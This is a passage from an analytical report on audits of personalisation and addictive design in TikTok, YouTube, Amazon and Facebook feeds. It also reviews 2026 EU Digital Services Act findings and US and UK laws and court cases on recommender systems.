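Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, looked for a gradual movement toward divisive material and mostly didn't find it. They ran 68 accounts located in the US, most of them for 15 days in September 2025. Each account showed an interest in the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics. A language model used each video's description and audio transcript to judge whether it matched the account's interests. If it did, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it.

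When accounts started with an interest in both cooking and a divisive topic, TikTok came to recommend almost only cooking videos. A second group of 32 accounts started with only a divisive topic but watched cooking videos when they appeared. TikTok recommended 6 climate videos to the eight accounts interested in climate change. It recommended 126 videos on vaccines, 735 on the flat-earth theory and 5,117 on US politics to the accounts interested in those topics.

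Accounts that supported one political side continued to see mostly that side, but their feeds did not become more one-sided. Four accounts that watched both sides saw mostly left-leaning videos, and that share rose from roughly 85% to 90%. Pecher and colleagues think current events may explain some of this.

The political feeds were heavily political almost from the start. Drift is a measure of change, so its absence doesn't mean these feeds were balanced. But the results do count against the claim that engagement ranking pushes every user toward conspiracy theories, and on vaccines and climate change TikTok's feed did nearly the opposite.

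Other audits had different results. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found a skew toward Republican content. Both results could be correct, since the researchers tested the feed at different times.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to be wary of any single audit. In early 2025, the team repeated audits from several years before. An earlier team had found that following an account influenced the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching did. Choosing another measure of personalization could also completely change their findings. On TikTok's website, following didn't seem to work even for ordinary users. Pecher and colleagues also used the website, while most people use the app. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to audit the app by copying accounts, so that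 researchers can test different controls on identical histories.

### Separating YouTube's pull from the viewer's

An audit can show that a feed recommends extreme videos, but not that the viewer would have watched something milder without it. Earlier work on YouTube often had this limitation. *Systematic review*, a survey of such studies, describes one in which automated browsing reached conspiracy videos after starting from innocuous topics such as martial arts and tiny houses. Another study found that YouTube was recommending fewer conspiracy videos over time.

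*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) made a better comparison. It used the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them consumers of far-right videos, from a panel of 87,988 US desktop users. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One picked the top video in the sidebar, one picked a random sidebar video and one picked a random homepage video.

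Accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those watched by the real users they were compared with, the opposite of what we would expect if YouTube were pulling people toward extremes. The difference was greatest for the heaviest consumers of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations practically disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

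This is the best evidence against the popular claim that YouTube radicalizes its viewers, at least for YouTube as it was in early 2023. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019, and nobody can rerun the experiment on the old version. The experiment's accounts also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

Like the experiments on long-standing users, the design can't account for any earlier influence recommendations had on viewers. If five years of YouTube recommendations had given a man a taste for far-right videos, he would now choose extreme videos himself, and a recommender that suggested slightly milder ones would appear to moderate his viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues can rule out, on average, that recommendations were pushing viewers beyond where their tastes already took them, but not that earlier recommendations had shaped those tastes.

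### What donated histories add

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (January 2023) describes itself as the first study of its kind on TikTok. It argues for using donated data on the grounds that automated accounts lack the authenticity and diversity of real users. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) examined 220 real timelines and found that personalization stayed roughly constant after the first 100 videos. If that is typical, feeds don't keep becoming more personalized, although their content could still get darker.

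The Washington Post collected a much larger set of 14.8 million videos that TikTok had shown to nearly 900 US users. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) reprints the analysis. For each video, the Post compared the number of mental health videos among the previous 50 with the number among the next 50. It then averaged the difference separately for videos people watched and videos they skipped. A user had to skip 2.2 mental health videos to undo the effect of watching one, compared with about 1.3 for videos about cats or politics.

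TikTok called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how the system works. One problem is that people's interests change from day to day. Someone who watches a video about anxiety to the end may be having a bad week and may go on to watch several more, and the Post's method would attribute the whole increase to the first video. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on related research, suggested that the topic might be sticky because people want it only some of the time. If so, the feed is recommending the topic as if people always wanted it.

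The article also shows how hard it is to call such an effect good or bad, since the same feature of the feed helped one user and later annoyed her. Amy Russell learned about ADHD from TikTok, got a diagnosis and said it had changed her life for the better. She then couldn't get rid of the videos, which became stranger and less trustworthy.

The Post also found that light users' viewing time rose from 32 minutes a day to 71 over five months, while heavy users' time stayed at around four hours (Gallagher 2025, *When TikTok Time Adds Up*). Some of the rise is probably a statistical artifact, because people classed as light users in an unusually quiet week tend to use the app more later. But the same effect should have lowered heavy users' time, and it didn't, so total use seems to have grown. The viewing histories can't show how much of that growth the recommender caused.

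### Amazon and the difficulty of changing one's mind

Very few people have tried to measure preference shaping in a commercial system over many years. One attempt, *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023), used about 51 million ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test whether it had become harder for readers to show Amazon's book recommender that their tastes had changed.

Rystrøm used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. Each reader gets a score for each category of book, based on how many books in the category they rate and how highly. The score's normal range is two standard deviations either side of its recent average. When a score rises above this range and later falls below it, Rystrøm counts a change of preference. The barrier is the sum of all the scores in between. For example, if a reader loses interest in thrillers after a craze for them, with four ordinary scores of 3 between the peak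 and the drop, the barrier is 12, and with six such scores it is 18.

After adjusting for how many ratings people made, the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, which compounds to 43% over 20 years. The increase is very unlikely to be chance, but Rystrøm says it is no "smoking gun" for manipulation, and that seems right. The study includes only readers who rated many books and then changed their tastes, about 51,000 people out of 15 million. Amazon's recommender also makes little use of ratings and learns mainly from browsing and purchases.

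The larger problem is that the study has no comparison group. The barrier would also rise if reviewers became more generous over the years, or if publishers put out longer series that kept readers in one genre. Attributing the increase to the recommender would require a comparison with similar readers who bought their books without it. The study is useful mainly as a first attempt at measurement, and it gives little reason to change the view that a shop's recommender is a minor risk.

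### Facebook's formula from the inside

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, supplied documents that show what the company meant its system to do, which audits and donated data can't reveal. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on the documents in September 2021.

The documents describe the point system behind Facebook's "meaningful social interactions", the 2018 formula that was supposed to favor friends and family. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction, such as the angry face, or a reshare without text was worth 5. A significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the person interacting was to the post's author. Four significant comments therefore earned a post 120 points before adjustment, more than 100 likes would, and the formula scored them the same whether the commenters were congratulating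 the author or fighting.

Facebook's internal researchers noticed the effects of the change, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had pushed them toward attacking their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. The estimate comes from a single team, and politicians have other reasons to go negative, but it matches Narayanan's observation that American politicians adapted to their feeds.

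One fix that employees proposed was to stop giving extra weight to posts that the system predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook made this change for posts on civic and health topics in 2020. According to an employee's notes of a meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, didn't want to extend it if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. This test was circular, because it relied on the measure that staff had identified as faulty.

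The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had cut the weight of an angry reaction from five times that of a like to four times in 2018, and to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity didn't fall. So at least one harmful weight had not been increasing engagement, yet the company took about three years to remove it.

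Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before the company existed. This is a fair answer to the claim that the formula caused polarization, and the experiments on political opinions mostly support it, but it doesn't address the narrower point that the formula rewarded content Facebook hadn't meant to reward, and that Facebook's own staff had said so. Haugen's selection of documents could exaggerate how worried the company was as a whole, since many of the memos came from teams whose job was to look for harm, but the formula's weights are on record regardless of her selection.

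The two episodes also bear on whether companies optimize for engagement because they can't measure anything better or because it earns money. With the angry reaction, the main obstacles were slowness and poor measurement, but Facebook had a remedy for reshares and limited it because of what the company might lose.

### TikTok's control group

Lawsuits have since revealed similar material about TikTok. In October 2024, reporters at Kentucky Public Radio and NPR read passages that Kentucky's lawyers had tried to black out in a complaint. TikTok had tested a prompt that encouraged teenagers to stop after an hour, and average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A project manager had written that the goal was not to reduce time spent. TikTok accused the state of quoting outdated documents out of context.

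A more serious disclosure followed in August 2026, when Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok document. In December 2021, TikTok said publicly that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos on subjects such as sadness or extreme dieting. But it withheld the change from about 10% of US users, around 15 million people. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok did this to find out whether the change reduced the time people spent on the app.

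One of those users was a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed his account and found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that 73% of the videos had themes of sadness or personal struggle, and 10% broke TikTok's own rules on suicide and self-harm. The reviewers wrote that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design".

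His feed was more concentrated than almost anything Amnesty's automated accounts had produced, which suggests that those tests did not exaggerate how concentrated a real feed could become. It was also an extreme case that became known because he died. His own viewing would have influenced what TikTok recommended, and the document can't establish that the videos caused his death.

Withholding a change from a random group is the normal way to learn whether it works. TikTok said in a court filing that some users in its tests continue to get the original version, and denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. The outcome it reportedly measured, time on the app, is more troubling. A safety feature that works by letting someone lose interest and put the phone down will reduce that time, so a company that judges the feature by this measure will see an effective feature as a failure.

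The control group was also more than nine times the 1.6 million people per group needed to detect a 10% rise in a disorder that affects one person in 1,000. In principle, TikTok could have combined the test with health surveys and learned something no outside researcher has been able to.

New York's attorney general added the experiment to an existing lawsuit in October 2026. The state also alleges that TikTok ran "ghost" and "placebo" tests on thousands of children and teenagers, including some who had tried to turn on a safety feature (The News International, *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments*, 2026).

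### What was public when legislators decided

The table shows which evidence was available when Parliament voted on 14 June 2023 and when negotiators reached the final deal on 8 December.

| Evidence | Public from | By Parliament's vote | By the final deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal's TikTok accounts | July 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Facebook's formula and its side effects | September–October 2021 | Yes | Yes |
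| TikTok's promise to break up clusters | December 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| First TikTok data-donation study | January 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues on YouTube | August 2023 | No | Yes |
| Rystrøm on Amazon (dated June 2023) | October 2023 | No | Yes |
| Amnesty International's 31 accounts | November 2023 | No | Yes |
| Kentucky's TikTok documents | October 2024 | No | No |
| Amnesty International's French tests | October 2025 | No | No |
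| Washington Post's donated histories | December 2025 | No | No |
| Pecher and colleagues on TikTok | March 2026 | No | No |
| TikTok's control group | August 2026 | No | No |

By June 2023, there was already strong evidence that one large platform, Facebook, had a misspecified objective. Its ranking weights and its employees' objections had been public for about 20 months. Several groups had also run small tests of TikTok, including one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in December 2022 on eating disorders and self-harm. Parliament could have used this material to argue that ranking formulas reward the wrong things, but in its recital it relied on the platforms' reach instead. The evidence that recommender systems shape users' preferences was much weaker, and still is.

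The evidence that arrived between the vote and the deal was mixed. A negotiator who read the YouTube study in August would have had good reason to doubt the more dramatic claims about radicalization. Amnesty's report gave a reason to worry about children, but it came out in November, when negotiators may already have dropped the entry on recommenders. The documents about TikTok's control group could not have influenced anyone in Brussels, because the public did not learn of the experiment, which the company had begun in 2021, until more than two and a half years after the deal.

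## What EU platform regulators found under the Digital Services Act

In 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok, Instagram and Facebook breached the Digital Services Act, partly because of how they recommend content. Its investigators used internal documents and data that outside researchers rarely see. The cases announced in February and July mostly concerned features around the feed, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In November the Commission challenged the ranking itself and asked TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos. The companies can still contest these provisional findings.

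### The duties, from disclosure to data access

The hypothetical short-video app from earlier ranks clips by predicted viewing time and return visits, and its feed is minimal risk under the AI Act. If 60 million of its 200 million users are in the EU, it is a very large online platform under the DSA, and the company has six duties that affect its recommender.

Article 27 of the DSA requires nearly all online platforms, except those run by small firms, to explain their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must state which criteria matter most, why those criteria carry the importance they do, and how users can change them. A company whose app favors clips people are likely to keep watching would have to disclose that. It wouldn't have to publish the weights, and it could keep a bad objective as long as it described it.

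Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. They can leave the personalized feed on by default, and the alternative can still optimize for engagement, for instance by showing everyone in Spain the clips with the longest average viewing times.

Under Article 34, the company must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, including harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. It must consider how severe and probable each harm is, and how its recommender influences the risk. The assessment would cover the extra sleep disorder cases in the earlier example, even though no doctor could trace any one of them to the feed.

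Article 35 then requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and its list of possible measures includes testing and adapting recommenders. Of the six duties, this one is most likely to force a company to change what its feed optimizes for.

Under Article 37, the company pays an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. It must publish the audit report and its own risk assessment, but it can remove confidential material.

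Under Article 40, the Commission can demand data and an explanation of how a recommender works, and researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. This should help with the shortage of public information that the OECD described, but it can't replace experiments because it doesn't let researchers assign users to different feeds. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok about researchers' access to public data, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

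The heavier of these duties apply because of a platform's size, and what the company must then do depends on the effects of its service. None of the duties depends on an entry in Annex III, so nobody has to decide in advance whether entertainment is a sensitive use of AI. Reddit and Roblox recently came under stricter oversight, without any change in the law, because they had passed 45 million monthly users.

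The approach has two obvious weaknesses. The company is the first to grade its own risks, and an app with 44 million users escapes most of the duties. It would still have to protect children, because that duty covers every platform open to minors except those of the smallest firms, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*

### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

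In its 6 February case against TikTok, the European Commission treated infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender as parts of one addictive design. It alleged that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, including minors and vulnerable adults. It said a constant supply of new videos rewards people for scrolling and puts their brains into "autopilot mode". It also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

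The Commission also considered TikTok's safeguards too weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. The test in the Kentucky documents supports the complaint about screen-time tools, since TikTok's prompt to stop after an hour reduced teenagers' average use by only 1.4%.

The Commission wants TikTok to adapt its recommender, disable infinite scroll over time, and introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night. A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

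In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (10 July 2026), the European Commission makes very similar allegations against Meta. It alleges that Meta did not consider how personalized recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll could lead to compulsive use, and that it ignored information about minors' use at night. It also alleges that teenagers can easily dismiss even the time limits that Meta switches on for them by default. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

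In the July case, the Commission also alleged that Meta disregarded how the "optimisation" of formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. This comes closer to the ranking objective than a complaint about autoplay does, because it concerns what Meta was trying to maximize rather than how it delivered the videos.

In both cases the Commission relied on the company's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to its questions, along with published research and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioral addiction. Its public summaries don't name the research. The experiments on TikTok and Douyin give the Commission some support, since people used both apps less with reduced personalization. But those experiments left infinite scroll in place, so they can't show how much it adds to use.

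Screen-time breaks also need testing, because such measures can backfire, as the celebrity videos about getting rest did. The Commission is asking for "effective" breaks and sensibly leaves their design open.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta case "contestable" and the decision largely strategic and symbolic. The DSA's articles don't mention autoplay or infinite scroll. The closest wording is in recital 83, which refers to interfaces that may stimulate "behavioural addictions", but recitals impose no duties. Article 34, however, explicitly covers serious harm to mental well-being and requires companies to examine their recommenders. The Commission therefore seems to have a stronger legal basis for demanding a better assessment than for demanding that a particular feature be switched off.

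The European Commission has less to prove under the DSA than an authority enforcing the AI Act's ban on manipulation. It can win by showing that a company didn't properly examine a foreseeable risk, or that the company's remedies don't work, without having to show that the feed made any particular teenager ill.

### The case against the "For You" feed

On 6 November the European Commission issued a further finding about what it calls rabbit holes, in which a feed repeatedly recommends similar and potentially harmful videos. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image.

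The detailed allegation describes a misspecified objective, although the Commission doesn't use the term. When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system counts this as interest and recommends more. But people can watch such videos because they are anxious, and may not want more.

TikTok gives users a "not interested" button, but the Commission found that it may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's choice to see less of something. In a hypothetical feed that ranks topics by expected viewing time, a user watches sad videos for an average of 40 seconds and cooking videos for 25. She taps "not interested" on a sad video, which halves that topic's score to 20, so cooking comes first. Once that cut fades to 30%, sad videos score 28 and return to the top, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

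That would fit what officials told journalists. They said the button stops working after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). They also said TikTok's "dispersion" techniques, which are supposed to vary the feed, are ineffective.

Investigators obtained internal documents and data and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". This made the videos a good test of the recommender, because any harm would have to come from repetition rather than from TikTok's failure to remove banned content.

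Outsiders can't easily judge how strong the evidence is. Twenty thousand videos is about what the 16-year-old in TikTok's control group would have watched in five weeks. That could be enough to show how a feed responds to test accounts, but not to estimate how many Europeans end up in a rabbit hole. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents other researchers from checking them. Amnesty International's smaller tests, whose methods are public, support the same conclusion.

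An official said the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm, which seems right for a finding about what the feed does. Determining whether TikTok's ranking gives up short-term viewing to change what people want, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated system did, would require much more access. The Commission alleges repeated exposure and harm to mental health, not preference shaping.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works. It pointed to the "direct and intuitive control" it gives users, which is one of the points in dispute.

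All three findings were still preliminary in mid-November 2026. Each company can read the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before deciding. If it confirms a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts at around $12 billion for Meta. A company can also offer binding commitments, as TikTok did in December 2025 to end the advertising transparency part of its case. No EU court has ruled on the findings, because a company can ask a court to annul only a final decision. After earlier preliminary findings, the Commission took a year or more to reach one.

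The Commission is also still investigating whether Facebook's and Instagram's recommenders create rabbit holes. In a separate preliminary finding of 24 July, it objected that TikTok lets 16- and 17-year-olds with public accounts have their own videos recommended to any user, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026). That objection is about whose videos the feed shows, and would arise under almost any ranking objective.

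### How TikTok rates its own feed

The Commission acknowledged that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 report, in which the company calls repeated videos on one theme "Concentrated Content". TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, that repetition may harm well-being even when each video follows the rules, and that recommenders may contribute to extended use.

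These admissions are significant, but TikTok doesn't examine whether its recommender's objective contributes to the risks. It attributes the risks for adults to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". When someone stays up watching videos until two in the morning, TikTok's system is also predicting which video will keep them there. To assess the objective, TikTok would have to test whether ranking by viewing time makes such nights more common.

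TikTok puts concentrated content in a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", with extended use, social comparison, dangerous challenges and other problems. It gives the whole category one set of ratings:

| What TikTok rated | Rating |
|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before safeguards | Medium-High |
| Risk after safeguards | Medium |

Even after safeguards, TikTok's rating is higher than "minimal or no risk", the Commission's phrase for recommenders in December 2023. The two judgments aren't directly comparable, because the Commission was describing recommenders in general and TikTok's category includes harms that have little to do with ranking. Since the whole category has one rating, it doesn't show how dangerous TikTok considers the recommender itself.

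The evidence for the lower rating after safeguards is weak. TikTok's main safeguard is dispersion, which applies to videos that are acceptable individually but may cause problems in a series, such as several sad ones in a row. Isola points out that the company supports the rating with data on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. That data doesn't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove.

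TikTok also doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". It measures how many people adopt the tools it offers users, which is a poor guide to whether the tools work. A more useful measure would be how many of the 50 videos someone sees after a given video are on the same theme, with and without dispersion. The Washington Post calculated something similar from donated viewing histories, and TikTok has far better data, including a comparison group of US users it withheld the changes from.

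The Commission criticizes Meta's risk assessments more broadly, alleging that Meta didn't consider certain features at all, including highly personalized recommendations. If that is right, Meta left one of the most important parts of Instagram and Facebook out of assessments meant to identify possible sources of compulsive use.

### Whether the cases target the objective

The changes that the Commission wants became more specific about ranking over the year.

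| Finding | Features around the feed | The recommender |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 6 February | Disable infinite scroll over time; add effective breaks | Adapt it |
| Instagram and Facebook, 10 July | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; add effective breaks | Make it less engagement-oriented |
| TikTok, 6 November | Make user controls easier to find and use | Rely more on explicit preferences; stop using viewing time; test it regularly |

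Officials distinguished the November case from those about notifications and endless scrolling. They told Martin and other journalists that it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that they were "addressing a business model".

The distinction matters because a company could remove every feature in the middle column without changing its objective. If TikTok made users tap a button after every ten videos, people would probably watch less, but the ten videos could still be the ones with the highest expected viewing time, and a depressed teenager could still get ten sad ones. Conversely, a feed that ranked videos by what people later called worthwhile could still scroll forever and keep some of them up too late.

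If TikTok stopped using viewing time to rank videos, it could still optimize for engagement. It could use likes and comments instead, though Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions" shows that a different set of signals can bring its own problems. TikTok could also still select for viewing time by testing several versions of the formula on live users and keeping whichever one holds them longest. To prevent this, the Commission would have to examine how TikTok chooses between versions as well as the formula itself.

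Explicit preferences are also much scarcer than viewing times. Someone who watches 300 videos a day gives TikTok 300 viewing times. If they react to a little over 5% of the videos, as Narayanan estimates, they also give it about 16 likes, comments and other reactions, most of which don't state what they want to see. A feed that relied on stated preferences would learn more slowly, particularly about new users and new interests, and people might well enjoy it less. TikTok can reasonably raise this as a drawback. But it gets those 16 reactions every day from someone who may use the app for years, and it can ask users more questions. The remedy looks difficult but feasible, and the requested regular testing would help show whether it works.

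### Proposals on children and consumers

In September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act. Under one of its provisions, platforms could no longer base children's recommendations solely on signs of engagement. Officials told journalists that the Commission's TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the DSA. According to Osborne Clarke, they advise platforms to prioritize what children explicitly ask for over signals from their behavior. The KIDS Act would make some of the guidelines' measures binding. Its rules would apply unless the platform had established that a user was over 18.

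The word "solely" leaves a large gap, since a company that gave 99% of the weight to predicted engagement and 1% to survey answers would arguably comply. Article 9 of the proposal may be stricter. According to Galissaire, it would forbid social media and video platforms from operating in ways "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Unlike the AI Act's ban on purposeful manipulation, this would cover a feed that encourages compulsive use as a side effect of predicting clicks. An authority would still have to decide how much use is excessive. Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

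The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-law proposal of 11 November, has less to do with ranking. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks, and mainly requires companies to let users turn them off. A user who turned off autoplay would still get the same videos in the same order. Domínguez de Olazábal works for EDRi, which campaigned for stronger rules.

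The proposed Digital Fairness Act would, however, make it easier to identify the decision someone makes by scrolling late into the night, which is difficult under the AI Act's ban on manipulation. It would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Consumer authorities could then examine whether a company had unfairly influenced that decision, even if the user spent no money. The Commission estimates that the whole package would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, a figure that includes the value of lost time.

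The Commission considered requiring companies to switch off attention-maximizing features by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Four months earlier, it had asked Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The two positions are compatible if the Commission thinks the risk is greater on the largest platforms, where the DSA applies. But a smaller video app would only have to offer an off switch and could keep the same ranking code. Even that requirement is some way off, because Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

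## What courts and platform laws outside the EU decided

US states and the UK have also regulated feeds without assigning them an AI risk tier. New York and California restrict personalized feeds for minors, and the UK requires platforms to keep harmful material out of children's feeds. In the US, young users, schools and states have sued platforms under negligence and consumer law. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming one young woman, and Meta agreed to pay nearly every US state, for a total of at least $12 billion. Neither outcome required a finding that recommenders in general are dangerous, and both left open whether ranking by engagement is negligent.

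### How New York and California define an addictive feed

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) both became law in 2024. They define an "addictive feed" in nearly the same way, as one that selects or ranks user-generated posts based on information about the user or the user's device. Both exempt search results, private messages and posts from accounts the user follows, provided the platform doesn't use other personal data to order them. A feed can meet either definition without evidence that it causes compulsive use.

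Suppose a platform could show a 15-year-old any of three feeds. The first uses her viewing history to rank clips by how long she will probably watch. The second uses the same history to predict which clips she will later call worthwhile. The third shows everyone in the state the clips with the longest average viewing times. The first two are probably addictive feeds under both laws and the third is not, although the second has the best objective.

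The use of personal data is still a defensible test. An investigator can check whether a ranking formula uses viewing history much more easily than they can establish what a company is trying to maximize, which was the difficulty with Brazil's draft. The Douyin experiment also suggests that personalization contributes to heavy use.

New York's law covers platforms on which addictive feeds are a significant part of the service. Crowell's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026) puts the threshold at 20% of user traffic interactions over six months. Without a parent's consent, these platforms may not show under-18s an addictive feed, or send them notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. According to WIND's *New York's ban on addictive social media feeds for kids takes shape*, feeds on apps such as TikTok and Instagram would instead show posts from accounts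 the young user follows.

New York released the final rules for its SAFE for Kids Act on 28 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. As of December 2026, teenagers in the state can still get personalized feeds without anyone's permission. From January, platforms must check the age of users who say they are adults. PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation restricting social media* (2026) lists the accepted methods, which include identity documents, images or video, and cross-checks of email addresses and phone numbers.

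Under California's SB 976, a platform may give a minor an addictive feed only if a parent has verifiably consented or the platform doesn't actually know that the user is a minor, according to Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Addictive Social Media Feed Ban and Default Privacy Settings*. A 14-year-old who enters a false birth date can therefore get the same feed as an adult. As enacted, the law replaces the second exception on 1 January 2027 with a requirement that platforms reasonably determine that a user is not a minor.

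In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the rule on feeds in California's SB 976. It also upheld a requirement that minors' accounts be private by default, as JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025) reports. But it blocked a provision on hiding the number of likes and sent the case back to the lower court. Meta filed its own lawsuit over SB 976 two months later.

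### Harmful content in British children's feeds

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 focuses on what children see. Services that children are likely to use must assess how their algorithms affect the risk of harm. They must also consider features that affect how much children use the service, and the Act gives autoplay as an example. They must prevent children from encountering pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and protect them from other material such as bullying and violent content.

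Ofcom, the communications regulator, set out what this means for recommenders in codes that took effect in July 2025. Under the codes, riskier services should keep content likely to be in the most harmful group out of children's feeds, and make other harmful content much less prominent. Large services should also let children signal what they don't want to see. Companies may comply with the law in other ways, but Ofcom can fine those that break it up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

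For the hypothetical short-video app, these duties work mostly like a filter on the ranked list. The app removes a clip that promotes self-harm, however high its score, and ranks the remaining clips as before. A feed of harmless videos that keeps a 12-year-old awake would be an issue for the risk assessment, but the filter wouldn't change the feed.

The UK's approach covers part of the "rabbit hole" problem that the European Commission alleges at TikTok. In its codes, Ofcom tells services to reduce the prominence of legal content that promotes depression or stigmatizes body types. But the platform has to recognize such content first, and a "what I eat in a day" video may pass any reasonable filter even though seeing forty of them could harm a child.

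### One plaintiff in Los Angeles

The first youth addiction case to reach a jury concerned a woman known in court as K.G.M., who was 20 at the verdict. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. According to The Washington Times (2026), she testified that algorithmic recommendations, beauty filters and push notifications had led to anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

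On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies liable for negligence and for failing to warn users. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) contain the same seven questions. Jurors had to decide whether each company was negligent in the "design or operation" of its platform, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other questions covered what the company should have known about the danger to minors, whether it gave adequate warning, and whether the lack of a warning contributed to her harm.

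The jury answered yes to every question. Ten jurors sided with K.G.M. on each one and two with the companies, according to Good Morning America. Nine votes were enough, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (2026).

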